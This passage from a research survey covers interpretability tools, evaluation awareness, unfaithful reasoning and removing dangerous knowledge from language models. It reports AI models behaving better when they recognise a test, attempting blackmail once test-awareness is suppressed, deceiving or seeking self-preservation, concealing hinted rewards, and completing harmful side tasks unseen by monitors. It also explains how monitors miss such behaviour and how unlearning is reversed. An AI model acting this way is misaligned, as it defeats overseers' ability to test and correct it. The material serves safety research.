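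- **Uniformity.** The model represents truth in the same way across subjects, so a probe trained on statements about sport should also work on statements about medicine.
- **Use.** The model relies on the representation when it produces its output.

Both proposals require that the model use the representation. The accuracy condition is compatible with Harding's requirement that error be possible, because a generally reliable estimate can still be wrong about one netball player. Coherence and uniformity add to Harding's conditions by ruling out a probe that has found a pattern specific to one set of prompts, even if that pattern affects the output.

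If representation requires use, a model does not represent a fact that a probe can read but no later layer uses. Its activations only contain the information. Representing a fact is then the same as using it, though using it, acting on it and disclosing it remain distinct. The choice of definition therefore affects whether a model meets the safety goal of ignorance. Suppose a probe can read the user's sex from a model's activations, but the model never uses it. The model is ignorant of the user's sex by Harding's definition, but not by the weaker one, which requires only that a limited reader can recover the fact.

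The weaker definition is safer for a developer to use. Whether a network uses a piece of information can depend on what the user asks, so information that doesn't affect one reply may determine the next. Experiments at Anthropic have produced this effect with a single passage of text.

### The Jacobian lens

A probe can look only for a fact that someone has thought of and labelled. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method that needs no labels. Their Jacobian lens translates the activations at any layer into a ranked list of words that the model is in a position to say, whether or not it goes on to say them. They used it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It works as follows:

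1. Take the activations *h*_ℓ,t at layer ℓ and position *t* in a text. A small change to them alters the numbers in the final layer, both at that position and at later ones. A table called the Jacobian records how much each final number changes for a small change in each number of *h*_ℓ,t.
2. Average these tables over positions *t*, over all later positions *t′* and over 1,000 ordinary texts. This gives one matrix for each layer:

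$$J_\ell=\mathbb E_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

3. Multiply the activations of interest by this matrix. The result estimates what they would contribute to the final layer in a typical text.
4. Convert the result into a score for every token, as the model does with its real final layer, and sort the scores. Here *W*_U is the model's own matrix for turning activations into token scores, and "norm" is its usual rescaling step:

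$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Averaging over many texts matters most, because in a single text a change to the activations might make the word "iron" more likely for reasons peculiar to that text. An effect that remains after averaging reflects a general link between those activations and the word.

The method also gives each token a direction in the activations, its lens vector, which researchers can use to replace one idea with another. Let *V* be a matrix whose two columns are the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", and let *V*⁺ be its pseudoinverse, the matrix that works out how much of each vector an activation contains. With σ standing for an exchange of the two amounts,

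$$c=V^{+}h,\qquad h'=h+V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big)$$

Gurnee and colleagues gave the model the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens at the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained it. When they swapped "spider" for "ant" and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

This result answers two of the earlier objections. The researchers never trained the lens on labelled examples, so it could not have learned that web-spinning animals are spiders. The exchange also produced the specific mistake that Harding's test requires. The exchange worked on 70% of 50 such questions for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and on 54% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

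Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that the network identifies the animal first and uses it to find the number. If the vector for "spider" simply contained some of the vector for "8", both swaps should start to work at the same layers.

### Facts a model can report and reason with

About 25 lens vectors are active at any position, and together they explain at most 10% of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues call this small part of the activations a workspace, after a theory of human consciousness in which only a little of what the brain processes becomes available for speech and deliberate thought. They take no position on whether language models have experiences.

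To test whether this small part is special, they built a representation of each concept without using the lens, by recording the model's activations when a user asked it to talk about that concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each representation into a part made of lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part contained only 6–7% of the variation.

In one test, the model had to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and name it. The researchers tried to replace its choice with another item, using either the lens part or the remainder, scaled to the same size. The lens part moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the remainder. The remainder's effect fell to zero when they stopped it from affecting the lens vectors at later layers.

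A similar test used 90 questions with an unstated middle step, like the one about the spider. Changing the lens part of that step made the model give the answer that matched the false step 61% of the time. Changing the remainder did so 28% of the time, or 6% when the lens vectors were held fixed. The content a model can put into words therefore seems to overlap heavily with the content it can reason with.

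Other abilities do not depend on the lens vectors. The researchers gave the model passages in a language such as Spanish, without naming it, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could spot a French sentence inserted into the text.

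A similar experiment covered line length, which a model has to track to break lines in the right place. The table combines the two experiments.

| Hidden fact | Task | Does the lens show it? | Does changing it there change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of a passage | Name it, or answer a question that depends on it | Yes | Yes |
| Language of a passage | Continue the passage, or spot a foreign sentence | Yes | Almost never |
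| Length of a line | State it, or give the first letter of the number | Yes | Yes |
| Length of a line | Continue the text with line breaks in the right place | Almost never | No |

The model breaks lines correctly while the lens shows no numbers, so it can evidently use a fact that the lens doesn't show. The lens can also show a fact that plays no part in the current task. If a fact had to be used to count as represented, the lens reading of "Spanish" would count as a representation for some of the user's questions and not for others. Whichever question the user asked, the reading shows that the fact is available for the next one.

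An instruction can also bring a fact into the workspace by accident. When the researchers told models to ignore a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, the concept appeared in the lens more often than when they didn't mention it, but less often than when they told the models to think about it.

Finally, they removed the ten strongest lens vectors at every token, except those for words the model was about to write. The version that covered the most layers reduced accuracy almost to zero on questions with an unstated middle step, but barely affected multiple-choice questions or judgements of whether a text was positive or negative. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results. Asking a model to show its working may therefore move some inferences from the activations into text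 that people can read.

### What the lens can miss

Gurnee and colleagues list several limits of the lens. It has a vector only for concepts that are single tokens, so an idea that takes two words appears in pieces or not at all. It produces a list of words without showing how they are related, and "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to many different thoughts. Some lists make no sense to a human reader. In the first third of the layers the readings are mostly noise, and the researchers do not know whether those layers represent no concepts of this kind or the lens fails to detect them.

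The main limit for safety is that practised behaviour, such as line breaking, can bypass the workspace. The researchers say a harmful habit might do the same if training had reinforced it enough. They recommend the lens as one tool for monitoring models but do not claim it is sufficient.

Anthropic published several invited responses to this work in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, raise the most important objection. They accept that some representations are available for report and reasoning, but doubt that these form a single workspace. Gurnee and colleagues had pointed out that many parts of the network read from the lens vectors. Butlin and colleagues reply that the method itself could produce this result,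 because a search for directions with large effects on future words will also tend to find directions with large effects inside the network.

The spider experiment holds up despite this objection, because choosing a direction that makes the model say "ant" does not guarantee that the direction will also make it count six legs. But the objection does matter for monitoring. If all reportable facts pass through one shared mechanism, a successful test on animals and countries is some reason to trust the lens on other subjects. If different kinds of fact have separate mechanisms, researchers would have to test the lens on each kind they want to monitor.

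Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated the central findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, so they are probably not specific to Claude. He expects the lens to miss important things and produce many false positives, and would use it more to suggest explanations for a model's behaviour than to confirm them.

Nanda also identifies a problem with experiments that remove lens vectors while a model writes a longer text. Removing the vector for a word makes the model less likely to write that word, which may change everything it writes afterwards. A change in behaviour could therefore come from the missing word rather than a missing thought. The objection is weaker for the question about legs, where the model gives a single answer and never writes the animal's name.

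### Knowledge that does not reach the answers

The internal evidence so far has concerned facts that a model works out from a prompt. Gekhman and colleagues studied facts learned in training and found an average gap of 40% between internal and external scores. One of their questions, about which company makes the Volvo B58, shows how such a gap arises. The right answer is Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The candidate answers included two correct ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, giving eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Gemma was more likely to write the correct answer than the wrong one in only three of these pairs, while the linear classifier applied to Gemma's activations scored the correct answer higher in all eight.

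Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge if some internal score beats every score based on its output probabilities, by more than chance would explain. All three models met this condition. A later test on the larger Qwen3-32B, with fewer sampled answers, found a gap of 12.5%. A better way of reading the activations than this classifier might find more hidden knowledge.

Some of the gap arises because a model can recognise an answer that it doesn't write. The best output-based score came from showing the model an answer and measuring how likely it was to call the answer true. Gemma gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of 0.98 on this test but never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. But it gave "BMW Group" the same score, and only the classifier distinguished the two answers.

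The 9% of questions mentioned earlier, on which the classifier ranked first an answer the model had never produced, might include some answers the model came close to producing. The figure was still 7.2% when the model also had to give the answer a probability below 1%. Always taking the model's most likely next word answered 21% of the questions correctly, and having the classifier choose among 1,000 samples answered 24% correctly. When the researchers added the correct answer to any set of samples that lacked it, the classifier chose correctly on 32% of the questions.

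These models failed to express who makes a bus, although their weights contained that fact and they had no evident reason to hide it. The secret-keeping models of Cywiński and colleagues, by contrast, had been trained to deny a fact that they could state. A model **fails to express** a fact if it cannot turn the information it contains into an answer, even when nothing discourages it from answering. It **withholds** a fact if it could state it but an instruction or its training makes it leave the fact out.

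In both cases, the activations reveal the fact more reliably than the replies do, so that gap alone cannot show that a model is concealing something. To test for concealment, researchers need to vary the conditions. A withheld fact should appear in replies more often when they remove the instruction, undo the training or choose a prompt to which the training does not apply. If the fact still does not appear in a thousand attempts under neutral conditions, concealment is a poor explanation, although training could have suppressed the answer so thoroughly that the two cases look alike.

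Some failures to state a fact fit neither description. Davide and Collovà tested Minerva on 25 facts and presented a falsehood about each in five ways. When the prompt presupposed the falsehood and asked about something else, the model went along with it for 18 of the facts. When the prompt stated the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model went along with it for between one and four, depending on the wording. The model could usually state these facts and had not been instructed to withhold them, but the question about something else did not call for them.

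They also looked at 25 cases in which the model repeated the falsehood while the lens still showed the true answer. Removing the lens vector for the false word restored the correct answer in 11 of them, while removing a random direction restored it in none. Nanda's objection applies here, because the procedure makes the false word harder to write, so the model has to write something else. The result shows that the correct answer was often the next most likely, but not that the model had compared the two answers and chosen to repeat the false one.

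## Evidence that models act on inferences they do not state

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in real use. Test prompts are rarely labelled as tests, but a model may recognise one from a contrived plot or an exam-like format. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test without mentioning it could behave well during testing and differently in real use, and the testers would have no obvious way to notice.

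Researchers have measured whether models represent this hidden fact, whether they state it, and whether their behaviour changes when an experimenter suppresses the representation. Few other hidden facts have been studied in all three ways.

### What models represent and what they mention

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models from four families. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one suggested a real user and the other suggested a test, for example by saying that the model was talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference between the activations for the two versions gives a direction, and the probe scores a new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction.

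The researchers used the probe to score real chatbot conversations and prompts from MASK, a standard set of questions that measures honesty. They reported the AUROC, which is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen MASK prompt as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1. For all six models, the probe scored above 0.7 at the best layer.

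A score of 0.7 means the probe still gets three pairs in ten wrong. At several layers, especially in the two Olmo models, it did worse than guessing. The two sets of prompts also differ in topic, style and length, which a probe could pick up without detecting anything about testing. Heidari and colleagues think these differences are unlikely to explain much, because the pairs that define the direction match in style and content.

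The Olmo developers have published versions of their models from several stages of training. The probe could already separate tests from real conversations in the versions trained mainly to predict text, and it separated them better after the models had trained on example replies. This fits the argument from prediction, since exam questions and casual chats continue in different ways.

The same models rarely mentioned a test. Each model wrote three replies to each of 1,000 MASK prompts, and GPT-5.4 scored every reply from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (strategic adaptation to the test). At least 93.9% of each model's replies scored 0.

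The probe also barely predicted which replies would mention a test. The rank correlation between its score and GPT-5.4's score stayed between −0.19 and 0.19 at every layer. For four of the six models, the best of ten random directions in the activations did better than the probe. The mutual information between the two scores stayed below 0.04 nats (about 0.06 bits).

This comparison was difficult for the probe because all 1,000 prompts came from MASK, so it had to distinguish one test question from another rather than a test from a chat. The scores also varied little. Even for the model that mentioned tests most often, nearly all replies had the same score, so a perfect predictor would have reached only about 0.24 nats. The result still shows that counting how often a model mentions a test is a poor way to estimate how often it represents one.

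Heidari and colleagues then added the probe's direction to the activations of four models as the models generated text. Pushing the activations towards the test side raised the average score for stated awareness by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Qwen3-32B responded irregularly and often returned nothing.

The direction can therefore affect a model's statements about being tested. The researchers did not measure whether it also changes how honestly the model answers, which MASK was designed to test. Strong artificial steering is also weak evidence of what the representation does at its ordinary strength.

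### Asking the model afterwards

Another way to measure recognition is to show a model a conversation and ask whether it was a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, did this with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and two older Anthropic models. Anthropic reports the results in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, a document describing the model and its safety tests.

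| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned a test without being asked | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Recognised a single conversation as a test when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Picked the test out of two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |

Opus 4.6's answers to direct questions suggest that it recognised tests more often than Opus 4.5 did, even though it mentioned them less often when it wasn't asked.

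The rise from 12.5% to 45.5% probably exaggerates the improvement. A model can score higher on single conversations just by answering "test" more often, and the Institute's summary doesn't include how often the models mistook real conversations for tests. Making a model choose between two conversations avoids this problem, because a model that tends to answer "test" still has to pick one. On that task, Opus 4.6 was only eight points ahead of Opus 4.5.

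A question asked afterwards can also prompt the inference it is meant to detect. If someone asks a model whether the tired netball player is a woman, the model may work it out only then, even if her sex played no part in its medical advice. The 45.5% therefore measures what Opus 4.6 can recognise when asked, which may be more than it recognised while working.

By contrast, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, observed high levels of stated awareness of being tested in two early versions of Opus 4.6. It decided it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and gave no formal assessment. The UK institute's scenarios had simulated AI safety research inside a company. How often a model mentions a test evidently depends on the test, so a low rate in one set of scenarios does not imply a low rate in another.

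### Turning activations into sentences

Researchers have to read a model's activations during a task to find out what it recognises at that time. A probe detects only the concept it was built for, and the Jacobian lens produces a list of single words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences.

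A natural language autoencoder has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer *V* receives the activations *h* from one token and writes a description *z* of them. The reconstructor *R* receives only the description and tries to produce the original numbers. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the average squared error:

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{h}\;\mathbb E_{z\sim V(\cdot\mid h)}\big[\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2\big]$$

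If the activations carry the idea that the user is Russian and the description leaves it out, the reconstructor has no way to restore it and the error rises. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained, where *h̄* is the average activation:

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal L}{\mathbb E_h\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

A reconstructor that always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

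This training doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two parts could develop a private code. The researchers discouraged this by first training both parts on text summaries that Claude had written, then penalising the verbalizer for drifting far from that style. To check for a code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

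The descriptions contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. General themes were more reliable than specific claims, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could check only claims about the text, and nobody can check claims about the model's beliefs in the same way.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) summarizes a search for evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. For each transcript, the researchers chose 50 random tokens from the model's replies and used a verbalizer to describe the activations at each one. Another model judged whether each description referred to a test, and the transcript was flagged if at least one did. The table gives some of the rates, including those from the summary.

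| Transcripts | Flagged as aware of a test |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems | 26% |
| A safety test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Real programming sessions inside Anthropic | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Real conversations on claude.ai | Under 1% |

The two flagged programming sessions were conversations about designing tests. The tool flagged more than 5% of transcripts in ten of the 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never stated any suspicion. The model stated awareness in more than 5% of transcripts in only one evaluation.

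Some of these detections matter less than others. On the programming problems, the descriptions sometimes named SWE-bench, but a model can recognise the format of a famous benchmark without suspecting that anyone is checking whether the model is safe.

The percentages also depend heavily on the rule for flagging. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, independently each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 would be

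$$1-0.999^{50}\approx 4.9\%$$

Checking more tokens would raise it further. The low rates in real use suggest that false alarms do not explain the higher figures. However, 26% does not mean that the model thought there was a 26% chance it was being tested, or that it recognised exactly 26% of the problems.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested whether the measure rises and falls as expected. They strengthened the model's representation of testing in six evaluations, and the tool flagged more transcripts in each. Weakening the representation had the opposite effect. They also made the prompts of 11 evaluations more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just run the experiment. The share of transcripts flagged stayed the same or fell in all 11, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

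The tool did worst in the one evaluation where the model often stated its suspicion that it was being tested. In this scenario, an AI assistant learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which gives it material for blackmail. The tool flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model stated its suspicion. The statements were a small part of long replies, so the 50 tokens could easily have excluded them, but even the descriptions of tokens near the statements did not mention a test.

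During the safety tests of Opus 4.6, Anthropic had used a similar reader on the same scenario, also with 50 tokens per transcript, and found very high rates of unstated awareness. The two results cannot both be good estimates of how often the model recognised the test. Other tools have problems too. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a model organism to signal awareness with a symbol, and probes, the Jacobian lens and activation oracles all failed to detect that awareness reliably. Researchers can use these tools to show that unstated awareness exists and to compare one condition with another, but not yet to measure how common it is.

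### Suppressing the awareness

A model could recognise a test without changing its behaviour. To find out whether recognition affects behaviour, Anthropic suppressed it in Opus 4.6. The researchers recorded the model's activations on pairs of prompts, only one of which indicated a test. In one pair, one prompt described the assistant as "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user", and the other described it as having a conversation. They then subtracted the difference between the two sets of activations at every layer, at about the highest strength that did not produce strange replies. They tried four such differences, along with controls built from irrelevant contrasts, such as a train arriving and a train leaving.

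Much of the evidence comes from automated audits, in which another model plays the user and tries to draw out bad behaviour across many scenarios.

| Behaviour of Opus 4.6 | Effect of suppressing awareness |
|---|---|
| Helping with misuse or following harmful instructions from the business using the model | Clear increase with one direction, little with the others |
| Seeking power, preserving itself or deceiving users unprompted | Smaller increase |
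| Blackmail, framing someone for a crime or sabotaging research | Stayed near zero |
| Flattering users or helping to mislead them | Stayed near zero |
| Answering biology questions | No significant change |

Suppressing the direction from the pair about a simulated conversation had the largest effect and also reduced stated awareness the most. With that direction suppressed, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more often than the unmodified Opus 4.5 but less often than the unmodified Sonnet 4.5. The biology questions checked for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. If Opus 4.6 had been sandbagging because it recognised the test, suppression should have raised its score.

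Suppression removed almost all statements about a test in the blackmail scenario, but the reader still found unstated awareness of the test at fairly high rates. Opus 4.6 may have declined to blackmail because blackmail is wrong or because it still recognised the test, which makes the absence of blackmail less reassuring.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues changed how often a model attempted blackmail. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on six versions of a blackmail scenario, and words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the Jacobian lens while the model read the scenario's emails. They then removed the lens vectors for 28 such words and word fragments and ran each version 30 times.

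| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Unmodified | Vectors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Stated that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

In most of the modified runs, the model still declined, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong whatever the model's situation. Recognising the test therefore only partly explains its good behaviour.

Nanda's objection to removing lens vectors applies here, because the model has less reason to doubt the threat if its chain of thought never calls the scenario fake. In most of the unmodified runs, the model also said it was in a test. The experiment is therefore better evidence that awareness affects behaviour than that *unstated* awareness does.

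Similar experiments on later models have given mixed results. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, which summarises Anthropic's findings for Claude Mythos Preview, suppression again increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. In Claude Opus 4.7, suppression reportedly increased deception more than it had in earlier models.

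Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 says that evaluation awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. Sonnet 5 stated some awareness in about 6% of audit transcripts, mostly in the most extreme scenarios, and did so substantially more often than earlier models. For this model Anthropic relied on probes and a follow-up question, neither of which can show what causes a behaviour. The model's answers to the follow-up question could distinguish real programming sessions from audits built from them, but the probes could not.

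### Suspicion of a test or suspicion of the user

In both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, suppression most clearly affects misuse. Anthropic suggests two explanations. Opus 4.6 may refuse harmful requests more often when it infers that it is being tested, in which case the tests make it look safer than it is. But considering whether a request is a test may also be part of how the model recognises misuse. An odd story about why someone needs the password to another person's account is a warning sign both in a test and in real use. If the model has the same suspicion in both cases, suppressing it removes a safeguard that also works in real use, and the original test results may be accurate.

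While Mythos Preview was refusing a manipulative series of requests about an illegal online marketplace, the verbalizer described its activations as an "adversarial safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". The description refers to both a test and a dishonest user, which shows how hard the two can be to separate.

If suspicion of a test were a normal part of recognising misuse, it should also appear when real users make harmful requests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report low awareness of being tested across their samples of real use, which included such requests. This is only weak evidence against the second explanation, because their tool missed awareness in the blackmail scenario, and because a model might treat a user as suspicious without representing anything the verbalizer would describe as a test. A better check would be to suppress the same direction while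 the model responds to known misuse from real users. If refusals also fell there, the direction would be part of an ordinary safeguard.

Researchers disagree about how much awareness of being tested affects models' behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues describe several studies that found effects on safety-related behaviour. In one, adding or removing thoughts about a test in the chain of thought changed how often models acted covertly. In another, steering awareness changed behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. However, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour* (Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, 2026) found that adding or removing statements of awareness had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models.

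Knecht and colleagues found small effects from editing the text of a chain of thought. Such edits leave any unstated awareness in place, so this finding is compatible with larger effects from changing the activations. Their results do suggest that a model which writes "this is probably a test" often goes on to answer as it would have anyway. Together, the experiments support the fairly narrow claim that recognising a test makes some models behave better in some scenarios. The size of the effect has to be measured for each model and behaviour.

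### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers have better control when they supply the fact themselves. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

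The hint is in the prompt, so the model does not have to infer it. The experiment tests whether a model discloses what it acts on. In another experiment, a model was trained in settings that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. It learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in most of the settings it mentioned them in under 2% of cases.

Newer models can also act on inferences they do not state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number after a line of code in the prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. Without the line, it always gave an odd number.

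The researchers then changed the representation without changing the prompt. They edited the verbalizer's description of the activations at the end of the line of code to say that even numbers were penalised. The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and the researchers added the difference to the model's activations at that one token. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. This meets the definition of acting on a represented fact without stating it, but it is a toy case, and the researchers call the model's behaviour on this prompt brittle.

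Models also differ in how much their reasoning reveals when they are told to hide what they are doing. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a harmful side task without making a monitor suspicious. Opus 4.5's reasoning mentioned the side task 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6's mentioned it 26% of the time. The reasoning of the later Sonnet 5, which is less capable than Anthropic's largest model, mentioned it every time, even when the model was instructed not to. So newer models do not always disclose less, and a developer cannot assume that a monitor that worked on one model will work on the next.

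### Hiring decisions

Race and sex are more like the netball example, because a model often has to infer them. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had commercial and open models decide whether to interview job applicants whose names signalled their race and sex. In earlier, simpler tests, basic instructions not to discriminate had removed most bias. Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

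With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. Any difference favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Models also showed bias when the only clue was subtle, such as the applicant's college. Their chains of thought gave no sign that race or sex had affected the decision.

In the open models, Karvonen and Marks found activation directions that corresponded to race and sex, and neutralised them. The differences in interview rates then usually fell below 1%, and always below 2.5%, while the models' general performance stayed about the same. The applications had not changed, so the earlier differences must have depended largely on those directions. Like any direction, these may also carry related information, such as social class.

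An employer who read the model's reasoning about one applicant would see an ordinary discussion of qualifications. The influence of race or sex shows up only when someone compares decisions on many matched applications, or changes the model's activations and runs it again.

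## Ignorance as a safety goal

Under the goal of ignorance, a model should not represent a given fact at all. For example, an employer who does not want race or sex to affect hiring could ask for a model that never infers them. Such a model cannot act on an applicant's race or sex, but its answers may still depend on a clue to them, such as the applicant's college.

A model can learn a fact from a training document, infer it from other things it has learned, or get it from the prompt. How ignorant the model is of the fact depends on how many of these routes a developer has closed.

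### Four strengths of ignorance

- **Absent from the training data.** No training document states the fact.
- **Absent from the weights.** The finished model has not stored the fact.
- **Not inferable.** The model cannot work the fact out from the knowledge it still has, even by reasoning in writing.
- **Not represented in context.** The model does not represent the fact even when the prompt contains clues to it.

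A model can have each kind of ignorance without the next. In *Connecting the Dots*, researchers trained models on distances between "City 50337" and known cities. Suppose that a developer wants a model not to know that City 50337 is Paris:

- The developer checks that no training document says so. Training on the distances can still store the answer in the weights.
- Suppose that the weights store the distances but not the answer. The model can recall several distances, write them down and work out which city fits them all.
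- Suppose that the developer removes the distances too. A user can paste a table of them into the prompt, and the model can find Paris from its general knowledge of geography.

To prevent the last of these, the developer would have to remove the geography or block the inference inside the network.

The example concerns a fact about the world, which a document could have stated. A model has no stored answer about a particular user or conversation, so the difficulty there is keeping it from representing such facts when the prompt contains clues to them.

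### Filtering the training data

The most direct way to keep a fact out of a model is to remove documents about it before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without text related to biological weapons. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the main training set by dropping every document that contained at least two words from a list of suspicious terms. In a milder version, a classifier restored roughly half of the documents removed from the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

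O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering with the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related knowledge that is fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on these questions, while random guessing scores 25%, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a test without visible options, which checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong ones. On that test, the filtered models did no better than chance, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

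The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. By comparison, a few hundred steps are usually enough for attackers to undo safeguards added after training. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps still take little compute. They expect getting the text to be the greater obstacle for an attacker, since the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce.

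Filtering out whole documents can miss knowledge that appears in fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from occasional French sentences in its English training documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens from the training data. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving knowledge of biology, in models with up to 1.8 billion weights.

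The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text so poorly that a model trained on unfiltered data could match it with about one 7,000th of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about one 30th. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss on multiple-choice biology questions. A more sensitive test, predicting the text of biology papers, showed some loss in biology, but less than document filtering caused for the same loss of medical knowledge.

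Rathi and Radford filtered medical tokens in two ways. One method replaced each token with a placeholder. The other left the tokens in the text but did not train the model to predict them. They note that a model trained the second way still receives these tokens as input and may form representations of them, so poor predictions of medical text would not rule out that it represents something about medicine.

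A model might also need to know something about a dangerous subject to recognise it and refuse, although the token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. O'Brien and colleagues describe studies in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate into bad behaviour. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but poorly for general tendencies. The ability to recognise a test probably depends on a lot of ordinary text, such as exams and fiction, so it looks like a poor candidate for filtering.

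Filters also remove useful text. Shilov and colleagues, whose own method is described below, report that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the relevant documents, but that only 44% of what it flagged was relevant. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that language models can do best when their training data isn't filtered at all. It studies filters for low-quality text rather than dangerous text, but it suggests that developers may have growing reasons to keep as much text as they can.

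### Unlearning

A developer who has already trained a model can try to remove dangerous knowledge from its weights. RMU, published in 2024 with WMDP, is one such method. It trains the model so that dangerous text produces scrambled activations while other text produces roughly the usual ones. Circuit breaking, a later method that O'Brien and colleagues compared with filtering, similarly pushes the activations for dangerous text into directions unrelated to their original ones.

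When the researchers asked the models the questions without further training, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering, and better on multiple-choice questions. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, with no special biology content, quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models as ignorant as before.

RMU is also easy to undo. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used it to remove biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia, then trained the model on biology again. After 50 steps, it predicted biology text as well as a model that had never lost the knowledge. A model trained without biology articles needed 325 steps. According to Rathi and Radford, a few steps of such training could still undo unlearning in 2026.

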